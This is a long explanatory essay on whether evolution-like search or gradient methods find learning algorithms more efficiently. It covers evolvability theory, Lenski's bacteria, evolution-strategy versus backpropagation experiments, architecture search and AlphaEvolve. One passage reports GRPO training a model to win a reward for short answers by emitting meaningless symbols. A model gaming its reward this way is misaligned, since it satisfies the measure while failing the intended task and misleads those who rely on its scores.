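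A small amount of information can still take a long search to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits in 32 bytes, but guessing it could take about 10^77 attempts. An engineer would likewise have to find the 12.5 megabytes that selection might have added since the Cambrian. The difficulty of that search depends on whether partly correct designs score better than wrong ones, and the number of bits doesn't indicate whether they do.

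### Evolution as a restricted way of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant addressed this question in a theory of evolvability first published in 2007. He treats an organism as a rule that chooses a response, such as fleeing or staying put, to each situation, and supposes that an ideal rule gives the best response every time. An organism's performance is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time, and −1 if they never agree. In each generation, the organism has a limited number of mutants, and each mutant lives through a limited number of experiences. Selection picks a mutant that performs noticeably better than the current organism or, if there is none, one that performs about as well.

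Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if this process gets close to any rule in the class, from any starting point, and the numbers of generations, mutants and experiences it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Under simple assumptions about which circumstances are common, rules such as "flee if it is large and moving and close" are evolvable.

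In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can master with *correlational statistical queries*. Such a learner can only propose a rule and receive an estimate of how well it correlates with the ideal one. This makes evolution a restricted kind of learning, since an ordinary learner can examine individual examples with their correct answers.

Parity rules show how much this restriction can matter. Suppose the best response depends on whether an odd or even number of certain switches are on, and the organism doesn't know which of 100 switches count. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible rules. If all switch settings are equally likely, every wrong rule has zero correlation with the right one, even if it is wrong about only one switch. Differences in fitness therefore can't guide selection toward the right rule before an organism has exactly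 that rule. A learner that sees individual examples can treat each one as an equation and solve for the relevant switches after a little over 100 of them.

This is an advantage for some deliberate methods, but not necessarily for gradient descent. When gradient descent averages over many examples, it too gets little information except correlations, and it also has trouble learning large parities. Feldman's theorem shows only that suitable mutation rules exist. He proved it by constructing mutations that make organisms carry out a learning algorithm step by step, and nobody has shown that DNA mutates this way.

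### Peaks that take too long to reach

Even when every step improves fitness, a population can take impractically long to reach a local optimum, or peak. Artem Kaznatcheev argued in 2019 that some fitness landscapes have peaks that evolution cannot reach in any reasonable time. Biologists had often assumed that a population in a stable environment soon reaches a peak. The obstacle is *epistasis*, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. If a mutation is helpful in some combinations and harmful in others, the uphill path can reverse earlier changes many times. If the length of the path doubles with every two sites added, the path on a landscape with 100 sites takes about 10^15 steps.

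Kaznatcheev found that evolution can be slow to reach the peak even on some landscapes with a single peak and no valleys to cross. This finding applies to populations in which one beneficial mutation at a time takes over. For some more rugged landscapes, he showed that no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The same limit applies to engineers who search the same landscape, so they can avoid it only by choosing an easier one. It also means that an organism's design may be far from even a local optimum after hundreds of millions of years.

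### Twelve flasks of bacteria

These theories don't establish how fast real populations improve, which Richard Lenski began measuring in 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical cells, in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Each day, his team moved 1% of every culture to a fresh flask. The transferred cells multiplied a hundredfold before the glucose ran out, which takes about 6.6 generations, and each population ended the day with roughly 5 × 10^8 cells. The team froze samples every 500 generations so they could later revive ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants.

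Relative fitness in this experiment is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates. It averaged about 1.5 after 10,000 generations and about 1.7 after 50,000. Improvement slowed sharply, but Lenski and his colleagues found that a power law, which rises without limit, fitted the data better than a curve that levels off. Kaznatcheev pointed out that hard landscapes should produce such slow, continuing improvement. The power-law fit is compatible with his theory but does not establish it, since other models of competing mutations give similar curves.

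One population made a much less gradual change: by about generation 31,500, some of its cells could feed on citrate, which was plentiful in the flasks but which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. By then, that population had grown for some 4,700 days and produced roughly 2 × 10^12 new cells, and all twelve populations together had produced nearly 3 × 10^13. At about one mutation per 2,500 cells, the citrate-using population had produced around a billion mutations, enough for every possible single-letter change to occur about 70 times on average.

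Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then restarted evolution from the frozen samples to find out why the trait had taken so long to appear. None of 8.4 × 10^12 ancestral cells gained the ability, but cells from after generation 20,000 gained it noticeably more often. An earlier mutation had apparently made the later one possible or useful. Kimura defined information as the negative logarithm of the probability of arising by chance, so a trait rarer than one in 8.4 × 10^12 represents about 43 bits. A limit of one bit per generation would have allowed it within about 43 generations. Such limits set only a maximum rate, and the actual wait depended on which mutations happened to come first.

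The wait also depended on how strongly the conditions favored citrate use. In 2016, Scott Minnich and colleagues reported growing *E. coli* where citrate was the main food left, so any cell able to use it had an enormous advantage. They obtained citrate users dozens of times, in some cases within about 12 generations. Lenski's cultures ran out of glucose and were restarted every day, which gave a weak citrate user little time to benefit. Selecting directly for the ability made the wait more than a thousand times shorter, but the experimenters had to know in advance which ability they wanted and have a test that could detect its first weak form.

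## Experiments that train the same systems both ways

Since 2017, several teams have trained the same or similar artificial neural networks with both evolutionary algorithms and backpropagation, a comparison that can't be made with bacteria. Backpropagation did better by a factor of thousands in some of these experiments, while evolutionary algorithms did better in others. The result depends heavily on the task and on what the researchers counted.

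The experiments cover three main settings. Some teams trained a network from scratch on examples with known answers, where backpropagation can compute the exact gradient of a smooth error. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a network plays a game or controls a simulated robot and learns from occasional rewards. The most recent experiments fine-tuned language models already trained with backpropagation.

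Efficiency can mean using few samples (the examples or game frames the network sees), few FLOP or little wall-clock time. These measures can rank methods differently. A method that needs ten times as many samples as another can still finish sooner if a thousand processors can share the work.

### Training from scratch

In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) trained a network with 3,274,634 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. At each step, their evolution strategy scored 10,000 randomly altered copies of the network on the same 50 images. They also computed the exact gradient for those images and compared it with the direction the evolution strategy had estimated. The correlation averaged 3.9%, compared with 39% between the exact gradients from two different batches of 50 images.

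The square-root rule for random directions predicts a correlation of about 5.5% for this network and population, so it was roughly right. Even with this weak correlation, the evolution strategy classified 96.99% of the test images correctly after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. That is more than twice as many mistakes. The evolution strategy also used about 3,300 times as much computation, because each of its steps took 10,000 runs of the network, while a step of backpropagation takes the equivalent of about three.

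Larger populations took too much computation to test, so Zhang and colleagues imitated them by adding random noise to the exact gradient. When they added enough noise to lower the noisy gradient's correlation with the exact one to the evolution strategy's level, the learning curve was almost identical to that of the real evolution strategy, including its short-term ups and downs. This supports the view that an evolution strategy with small changes is gradient descent plus noise.

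Over 40,000 steps, the imitation reached 98.39% accuracy with a correlation of 4% and 98.99% with a correlation of 20%. Gradient descent without added noise reached 99.11%. A real evolution strategy needed about 274,000 altered copies per step to reach a correlation of 20%, or one copy for every twelve parameters. It could nearly match gradient descent's accuracy in the same number of steps, but with about 90,000 times the computation, which is still well below the factor of 3.3 million one might expect from the number of parameters.

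Language modelling is a harder test. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. Large populations are normally impractical because every altered copy needs its own set of weights, and the processor spends most of its time fetching them from memory. To avoid this, they built each change to a weight matrix from two short lists of random numbers. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 then needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million, and the processor can do the main calculation with the shared weights for all the copies together. Each change has a very restricted form, but averaging many of them removes that restriction. With large populations, the method trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than an ordinary evolution strategy.

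With the largest population, the small model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of test text. A transformer, the standard type of language model, with the same depth and width reached 3.58 when the team trained it with backpropagation on the same number of passages per step. The evolution strategy achieved its lower error using about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

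Even the win on data doesn't show that evolution strategies beat gradients on the same network, because the evolved model was a recurrent network that used only whole numbers, while the other was a conventional transformer. The transformer was also trained with plain gradient descent, which is rarely the best way to train one. Both results are poor by current standards, since large language models get below one bit per byte on typical English text.

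The 180-fold figure probably understates the difference in arithmetic. Each step of the transformer's training used 16 passages. If every altered copy read one passage, the largest population did 65,536 times as many readings as the transformer. Backpropagation requires extra work for each reading, which reduces the ratio to about 22,000. The ratio in GPU-hours can be much lower because a batch of 16 passages leaves a modern processor mostly idle, and because whole-number arithmetic is fast.

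A population of two did far worse than the larger ones on the same data. Fine-tuning turned out to be quite different.

### Learning from sparse rewards

Backpropagation does so well on digits and text because the exact gradient is available. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually can't differentiate through the game or simulated world, so the standard workaround, as with graded answers, is a *policy gradient* method. The system tries actions partly at random, and backpropagation adjusts it to make the successful ones more likely.

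Salimans, Ho and colleagues pointed out in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the noise in a policy gradient grows with the number of actions in an attempt. An evolution strategy makes one random change to the parameters and keeps it for the whole attempt, so its noise doesn't grow with the number of actions. Evolution strategies should do relatively well when attempts are long, actions have lasting effects, and there is no good way to predict future rewards.

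The first experiments compared the evolution strategy with TRPO, a policy gradient method, on simulated robots controlled by small networks with two layers of 64 units. They measured how many simulation time steps each method needed to reach the score that TRPO reached after five million. The evolution strategy needed 7.9 times as many steps as TRPO for a two-legged walking robot and 6.9 times as many for a hopping robot, but only 0.3 times as many for a swimming robot.

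Salimans and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with A3C, a reinforcement learning method from 2016, on 51 Atari games. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used about three times as many frames per game (a billion against A3C's 320 million), but about the same amount of neural-network computation, because it skipped backpropagation and didn't need a second network to predict rewards.

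The evolution strategy took about an hour of wall-clock time on 720 processor cores, compared with a day for A3C. Each machine had to send only a score, because the others could reconstruct its random changes from a shared seed, whereas policy gradient methods have to send whole gradients between machines. Training a simulated humanoid took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. These runs used about 200 and 240 core-hours respectively, so the extra machines shortened training without reducing the total computation.

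The evolution strategy was unreliable at first because many altered networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen. The team fixed this by changing how the networks normalized their inputs. The method still did not solve the problem of finding rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, it scored zero. A3C did little better, scoring 53.

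*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested an algorithm closer to natural selection. This genetic algorithm kept a population of 1,000 networks, each with more than four million parameters. In every generation it made randomly changed copies of the highest scorers, without any averaging or estimate of a gradient. After a billion frames on each of 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm had the best score on three. An evolution strategy and DQN (an older reinforcement learning method) each had the best score on three games, and A3C had the best score on four.

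DQN used only 200 million frames but took seven to ten days. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer and, by the paper's count of network passes, used a fifth of the computation. The genetic algorithm did much better on some games and much worse on others. It scored 4,536 on *Frostbite* against DQN's 797, but 1,850 on *Asterix* against A3C's 22,140.

In the most revealing comparison, Such and colleagues generated networks at random and kept the best one, using about as much computation as the genetic algorithm. Random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. In *Frostbite*, the player has to jump across moving ice to build an igloo and then enter it. Random search found a network that did this in less than an hour and scored 3,620 points.

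So a draw on Atari is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. Some of the games were easier than researchers had assumed, and the gradient methods of the time did badly on them for reasons nobody fully understood. The paper also compared the genetic algorithm with the original DQN, although improved versions already existed. The genetic algorithm did beat random search on all 13 games, clearly on nine, which shows that selection helped.

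On the humanoid task, however, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and produced a slightly worse walker. In a version of the deceptive maze that gave the networks an image as input, only novelty search reached the exit. The genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and two gradient methods all failed.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning for reasoning usually trains a pre-trained model with a sparse reward, a right-or-wrong mark at the end of a long answer. Many developers use GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several sampled answers to the same question.

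In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with GRPO and PPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 950 can be made from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The team used seven models with between half a billion (0.5B) and eight billion (8B) parameters. The evolution strategy needed only thirty altered models at a time.

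All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples, so the comparison was by samples. The percentages of puzzles solved were as follows:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best result with PPO or GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
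| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In most cases the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning's final score with less than a fifth of the examples. It also did less arithmetic per example because it skipped backpropagation. On robots and Atari, by contrast, evolution strategies usually needed more data than reinforcement learning.

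One possible reason is that GRPO can learn little about solving a puzzle without a correct answer to reinforce. The smallest model solved one puzzle in a thousand before training, so a group of thirty sampled answers had only about a 3% chance of containing a correct one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the parameters can create a better model to continue from, even when the original almost never succeeds. They also suspect that pre-trained models have a low effective dimension, which would explain why thirty changes are enough.

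It is less clear whether the large margins would hold if the reinforcement learning methods were better tuned. For each model, the team tried four combinations of settings for PPO and four for GRPO, but used one fixed combination for the evolution strategy. They present this as generous to reinforcement learning. But they found the reinforcement learning methods very sensitive to those settings, so a search over four combinations could easily have missed much better ones.

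Later comparisons found smaller differences. Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models, the family in which Qiu's team had found the widest gaps, and got results similar to GRPO's. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) report that evolution strategies and GRPO match in accuracy, though they change the model differently. On present evidence, evolution strategies can compete with reinforcement learning on this kind of task, but it is doubtful that they generally need fewer samples.

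The Hyperscale experiments did produce a clear win over GRPO, using a different measure and a different kind of model. The model was RWKV-7, a recurrent language model that needs little memory while generating text. On a single GPU, the evolution strategy could generate 1,024 answers at once with a 1.5-billion-parameter version, while GRPO had room for only 64. After training on the same hardware for the same time, the model solved 35% of Countdown puzzles with the evolution strategy and 23% with GRPO.

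The evolution strategy generated many more answers in that time. It made 618 updates and GRPO made 915, so if each update used one batch, it generated about 633,000 answers and GRPO about 59,000. On a set of school mathematics problems, with a larger model and eight GPUs, the same calculation gives 2.1 million and 87,000. The evolution strategy won because it kept the hardware busier. Backpropagation makes GRPO's work per answer perhaps four times as great, but the evolution strategy still did roughly three times as much arithmetic in the first experiment and six times as much in the second.

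Training a model of 14 billion parameters with GRPO required more memory than was available, but the evolution strategy raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30% in 12 hours on 32 GPUs. The evolution strategy is therefore useful to developers with limited hardware, though companies with larger clusters routinely use backpropagation on models of this size and above. Lower memory use is also the main advantage of the method in *ESSAM* (2026), which combines an evolution strategy with a technique for finding flat regions of the error surface, where small changes to the parameters increase the error only slightly.

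In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether they were correct. GRPO sometimes trained the model to earn this reward with short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the team added a penalty for departing too far from the original model. The evolution strategy avoided this problem without the penalty. It reached similar rewards with smaller changes in the model's behaviour, and its results varied much less between runs.

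They took the smaller change as a sign that the model had kept more of its earlier abilities. But this experiment used two training questions and eight test questions, all as simple as naming the capital of France. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities while a network learns a new task. Its experiments repeated Qiu's method alongside GRPO, with GRPO sampling 30 answers per question to match the 30 altered models in Qiu's method.

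If the method does cause forgetting, a comparison on one task makes it look better than it is. The replication also found that putting the Countdown prompts into the model's usual chat format improved the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These experiments may therefore partly measure how quickly a method teaches a model to handle an unfamiliar format, which is easier than teaching it to reason.

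Gradient methods also do better in fine-tuning when developers have a correct answer for every example and an error that varies smoothly with the parameters, as in the experiments by Malladi and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which a genetic algorithm adjusted about 9.5 million parameters of a pre-trained network and did worse than Adam, a standard gradient method. The gap closes when the model is scored only at the end of a long answer, because reinforcement learning then also has to estimate its gradient from samples.

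All this fine-tuning also starts from models that gradient methods had already trained with far more computation. Alibaba trained the Qwen-2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with seven billion parameters. Qiu's team ran the evolution strategy for 500 rounds, each with 30 altered models and 200 puzzles. If every altered model tried every puzzle and wrote 1,000 tokens, the total was about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. On those assumptions, the earlier training by backpropagation took almost 20,000 times as much computation as the evolution strategy.

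### Searching for a network's design

In the experiments described so far, people chose the structure of the network and an algorithm adjusted its parameters. Architecture search automates part of choosing the structure. In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary algorithm to design AmoebaNet, a family of networks for recognizing images. The algorithm kept a population of 100 designs. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the best with one small change, trained the new network with gradient descent, and discarded the oldest design.

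The evolutionary search that produced AmoebaNet trained about 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The best version of AmoebaNet had an error rate of about 2.55% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Evolution had higher accuracy early on, but reinforcement learning, searching the same space of designs, eventually reached about the same accuracy.

In the same year, Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang introduced DARTS, which makes the choice of design continuous so that gradients can guide it. DARTS starts with a weighted mixture of all the candidate operations for each connection. Gradient descent adjusts these weights along with the network's ordinary parameters, and at the end DARTS keeps the operations with the largest weights. The search took four GPU-days and produced a network with an error of about 2.76%.

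At face value, the gradient method needed almost 800 times less computing time for a slightly worse result. Part of the difference comes from the GPUs, which were of different generations. More importantly, DARTS changed two things at once. It replaced evolution with gradients and trained one large network containing all the candidate designs instead of training thousands of networks separately.

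Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed in 2019 how much the second change matters. They also trained one large network with shared parameters, but picked designs from it at random and kept those that scored best. Their average error on CIFAR-10 was about 2.85%, close to that of DARTS, and their random search did slightly better than DARTS on a small language-modelling task. Most of the apparent 800-fold advantage therefore came from testing designs with less computation, which an evolutionary algorithm could do too.

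The search space may also have left little room for any method to beat random choice. People had already chosen the available operations and how to stack the resulting blocks, and most of the networks they allowed were good. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point between clever search and random choice in that space is weak evidence of how the methods would compare in a space where nearly every design fails. Evolution presumably faced a space more like that, since most random changes to a brain's wiring don't produce a working brain.

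### How far these searches are from evolution

The largest population in these experiments had about a million members. One of Lenski's flasks held nearly 500 times as many bacteria at the end of each day, and Cotra assumes 10^21 animals alive at once. Within its billion frames, the Atari genetic algorithm ran for at most 1,834 generations, whereas Worden estimates that there have been 100 million in our own ancestry since the Cambrian. An animal's reproductive success depends on its whole life, but the Atari networks played for at most 20,000 frames per game, or less than six minutes, and the language model trained from scratch was updated after every 100 characters.

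This difference in scale matters more because the results follow no steady trend. Evolutionary methods needed anywhere from tens of thousands of times as much computation as gradient methods, for digits, to no extra computation, for some fine-tuning tasks. Nobody can extrapolate from these results to an unknown search for general intelligence that is more than ten orders of magnitude larger.

The algorithms also differ from natural selection. An evolution strategy averages thousands of altered networks into a single parent for the next step, and Zhang and colleagues note that nothing in nature combines even hundreds of individuals at once. The genetic algorithm is closer to natural selection, and it was slower on the humanoid. If that holds more widely, experiments with evolution strategies make blind search look more efficient than it is. But Such and colleagues left recombination out of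 their genetic algorithm, and recombination may let sexual populations accumulate useful changes much faster.

In most of the experiments, a candidate didn't learn while the algorithm was scoring it. An Atari network had the same parameters at the end of a game as at the beginning. Natural selection, by contrast, favored brains partly for how well they learned. The architecture searches are the exception. AmoebaNet's candidates learned before the algorithm scored them, but they learned by backpropagation, which people had already invented, so the search could improve the network's architecture without having to discover a way to learn.

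## How learning algorithms are found in AI research

Natural selection had to find both the brain's wiring and the rules by which synapses change. If training a network corresponds to a lifetime's learning, then AI researchers have mostly done the equivalent search themselves, by thinking and running experiments, though some teams have tried to automate it.

### What people worked out

Backpropagation came from calculus. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970 while studying rounding errors, and Paul Werbos soon proposed using it to train models. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way could develop useful internal features that nobody had specified.

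The transformer was designed to solve a known problem. Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which wasted hardware built to do many calculations at once. In 2017 a team of eight, most of them at Google, removed the word-by-word processing and relied on attention, an existing technique that lets a network combine information from anywhere in the text. Their paper reports results for about twenty variants of the design.

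Training recipes owe more to trial and error. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes), says optimizer designers have traditionally relied on mathematical analysis, intuition and tuning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* says people found the update rules of reinforcement learning by hand over many years. Sometimes nobody can explain why a change works. In 2020 the Google researcher Noam Shazeer tested several versions of one transformer layer, found some that lowered the error, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Many later models use one of these versions.

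Shazeer's experiment was a kind of selection, but only among a handful of formulas that an expert already thought plausible. This fits Byrnes's claim that people are the lead designers. Automated searches that start with less knowledge need many more candidates.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from empty programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve whole learning algorithms without a language model. Each candidate is a program with three parts. *Setup* prepares the memory, *Predict* turns an example into an answer, and *Learn* uses the correct answer to update the memory. The programs can use 65 operations from high-school mathematics, such as adding two lists of numbers or taking a sine. The team deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

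In the main experiments, every program starts empty. The search selects programs to copy and discard as the AmoebaNet search does, and usually makes a random change to each copy. The change may add or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's inputs, or replace a whole part of the program with random instructions.

Good algorithms are extremely rare among such programs. For linear regression, one of the simplest learning tasks, random sampling found one acceptable algorithm per 10^7 programs, and evolution was five times as efficient. Evolution's advantage grew on harder tasks, and random sampling found no acceptable algorithms for nonlinear data.

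Evolution found a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation, but the team helped considerably by allowing only the operations that two-layer networks use and fixing the length of each part of the program to match a known solution. The evolved rule was only approximately right for the second layer. When the team scored programs on a single task, the evolved program had the correct weights written into it. A learning rule evolved only when they used many tasks with different answers. This supports the earlier suggestion that brains had to learn because a genome couldn't store everything an adult needs to know.

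In the main experiment, the team removed these restrictions and ran 10,000 processes, each on its own processor core. Runs typically lasted five days, and each core tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second, so a full run covered roughly 10^13 programs, many of them duplicates. The best algorithm distinguished pairs of image categories with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The search had found a way to compute the gradient for the algorithm's weights and rescale it to a fixed length.

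If each core performed 10^10 FLOP per second, the run used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a billionth of a trillionth of Cotra's figure for evolution. The search produced a modest improvement on a kind of network that dates from the 1980s. The programs could not represent convolution, a standard technique for recognizing images, so more computation alone would not have led the search to modern designs.

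### Starting from a good optimizer

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used evolution on a much easier problem. They searched only for an optimizer, supplied the gradients, and started every population from AdamW, a widely used hand-designed optimizer. Their programs could combine 45 mathematical functions. Even so, the best of more than two million randomly generated programs was much worse than AdamW, while the evolutionary search found programs that improved on AdamW.

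The search produced an optimizer called Lion. AdamW keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, and it uses a second average, of the squared gradient, to adjust the size of the step. Lion keeps only the first average, combines it with the current gradient, and uses only the sign of the result. If the combined values for two parameters are 0.3 and −0.002, Lion lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount, apart from a separate adjustment that shrinks large weights.

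To limit the computation the search needed, Chen and colleagues tested candidates on small training tasks that took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the rest were equivalent to earlier ones. The whole search used about 3,000 chip-days. At the chip's peak speed of 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP per second, that is at most about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

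Many candidates did well on these small tasks but got worse on larger ones, so the team tested promising programs on increasingly large tasks. They also simplified the winner by hand, removing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine without making it worse. The result resembled signSGD, an optimizer people had designed years earlier, which also uses only signs.

Lion reduced the compute needed to pre-train some image models by up to fivefold and sped up the training of small language models by 1.5 to 2 times. However, larger language models trained with Lion on 1.6 trillion tokens predicted text no better than those trained with the standard optimizer, though they did slightly better on a set of language tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* cautions more generally that an optimizer that works on small tasks may not transfer to full-scale language-model training.

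### Improving a learning rule with gradients

Searching this way is even harder in reinforcement learning, where each test usually requires a slow simulation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left direct evolution of programs out of its experiments partly for this reason, noting that the search that found Lion took about 30,000 evaluations per run even with a good starting point.

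Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used gradients instead. Their learning rule is a neural network that produces targets, and an agent (a system that learns to act) adjusts its predictions and behaviour towards them. They improved the rule with meta-gradients, which are computed by backpropagating through the agent's own updates, as *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* explains.

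Suppose, for example, that a parameter *x* is 0, its error is (*x* − 6)², and the only adjustable part of the learning rule is the step size. The gradient is −12, so a step size of 0.1 moves *x* to 1.2 and leaves an error of 23.0. A step size of 0.11 leaves an error of 21.9. Near 0.1, the error after learning falls at a rate of about 115 per unit of step size. Backpropagation through the update computes this rate directly, and it can do the same for every number in a much more complicated rule.

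*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, reports that the rule found by training agents on Atari games beat earlier hand-designed rules on those games. It scored 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on benchmarks that the team had not used to find it, including the game *NetHack*. A second rule, found using a wider range of environments, did better still.

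So even an outer search for a way to learn does not have to be evolutionary. Meta-gradients still require a differentiable rule, and Metz and colleagues found that they can become unusable when they pass through many updates. The team also didn't have to discover backpropagation, because the agents already used it to adjust their parameters.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, brought evolution back in a different form. Random edits to a program usually break it or do nothing, so AlphaEvolve asks a language model to suggest edits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

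1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that gives each version one or more scores.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt with other earlier programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. A fast model provides most of the ideas, and a more capable one provides occasional better ones.
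4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator, often starting with quick tests to eliminate bad versions.
5. The new program goes into the database, which favours high scores but also keeps a variety of programs, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, they could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve also reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

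AlphaEvolve did this by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to look for multiplication methods. It started with a standard program that used the Adam optimizer. Over 15 mutations, it changed the optimizer and added random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. Evolution was the outer search and gradient descent the inner one, as with AmoebaNet, but here a model trained by gradient descent proposed the mutations.

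Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One evolved formula, which helps to decide which machine should run each job, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources that would otherwise sit idle. Another made an important matrix-multiplication program 23% faster on average than the version with expert-written rules, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Finding this formula took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. These are Google's own measurements, but improvements that a company uses in production are better evidence than scores on a test chosen for publication. They all improve existing algorithms rather than introduce a new way to learn.

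A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's chips and had found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Google made the system available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026).

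Other developers have built open-source systems on the same plan. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same budgets.

### How much does selection contribute?

The AlphaEvolve paper reports tests of the system with parts removed. Without evolution, the language model received the same initial program every time, and the results were clearly worse on both tasks tested: matrix multiplication and the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size. Using only a small language model also worsened the results on matrix multiplication. None of the tests replaced the language model with random edits.

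*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random sample of earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for new ones. Neither uses scores to choose which programs to build on. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six.

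This result seems to contradict the AlphaEvolve experiments because the two studies removed different parts of evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve without evolution could not build on earlier programs, whereas Gideoni and colleagues' second method could, and it did somewhat better than their first. Much of the benefit of evolution may therefore come from showing the model earlier attempts, and less from choosing the best ones.

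The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions is an important exception. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while the simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but it shows that sampling on a small budget cannot replace every long search. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and they cite later work in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems.

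The contribution of selection also seems to depend on how new candidates arise:

| Search | Source of new candidates | Programs per run | Compared with sampling without selection by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Random edits | Roughly 10^13 | Five times as efficient on an easy task, and further ahead on harder ones |
| Lion | Random edits, starting from AdamW | 200,000 to 300,000 | Better, even when random sampling had four times the compute |
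| ShinkaEvolve, as tested by Gideoni and colleagues | Language model | 500 to 800 | Better on five of nine problems against independent sampling, and on three of nine against sampling with earlier programs |

Nearly all random edits produce bad candidates, so a search that relies on them has to accumulate rare improvements. A language model's first attempts are often reasonable, so less selection is needed. Random choice did well in the architecture searches because the candidates there were also often reasonable. However, the three searches in the table had different tasks and budgets, so a fair comparison would require testing random edits and a language model on the same problem.

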